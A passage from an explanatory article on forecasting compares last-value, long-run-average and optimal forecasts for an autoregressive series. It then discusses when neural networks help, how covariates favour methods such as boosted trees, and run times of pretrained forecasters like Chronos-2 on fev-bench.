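| Last value | $2(1-\rho^h)$ | 0.20 | 1.84 |
| Long-run average | $1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best possible | $1-\rho^{2h}$ | 0.19 | 0.99 |

The best possible forecast $h$ steps ahead is $\rho^h$ times the last value. A regression with one weight can learn this, so a network cannot do better than the regression at any horizon. The best possible forecast improves on repeating the last value by only 5% at one step and by 46% at 24 steps, where the long-run average is practically as good. A paper that compared a network only with repeating the last value could present the larger improvement as a strength of the network at long horizons.

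A network can help when the series contains a predictable pattern that simple formulas cannot express, such as an effect of temperature on demand that reverses between winter and summer. The noise must also be low enough, or the data plentiful enough, for the network to learn that pattern. For long-horizon forecasts, the pattern must also persist, as daily and yearly cycles do.

**Covariates** can favour either neural networks or simpler methods. Boosted trees handle prices, promotions and holidays easily, which helps to explain their success in M5. TiRex has a high average score but does not use covariates, so it may be a worse choice than Chronos-2 or TimesFM-3 for a shop with frequent promotions.

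**Run time** used to favor simple methods, but now it mostly counts against training a new network. On fev-bench, TFT needed a median of 829 seconds per 100 series, while the pretrained Chronos-2 needed 0.8. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the pretrained forecasters ran on a graphics processor and the other models did not. It also leaves out the computation for pretraining, which the developer has already done. But pretrained forecasters don't need special hardware. Nicolaysen ran three of them on an Apple M1 processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.
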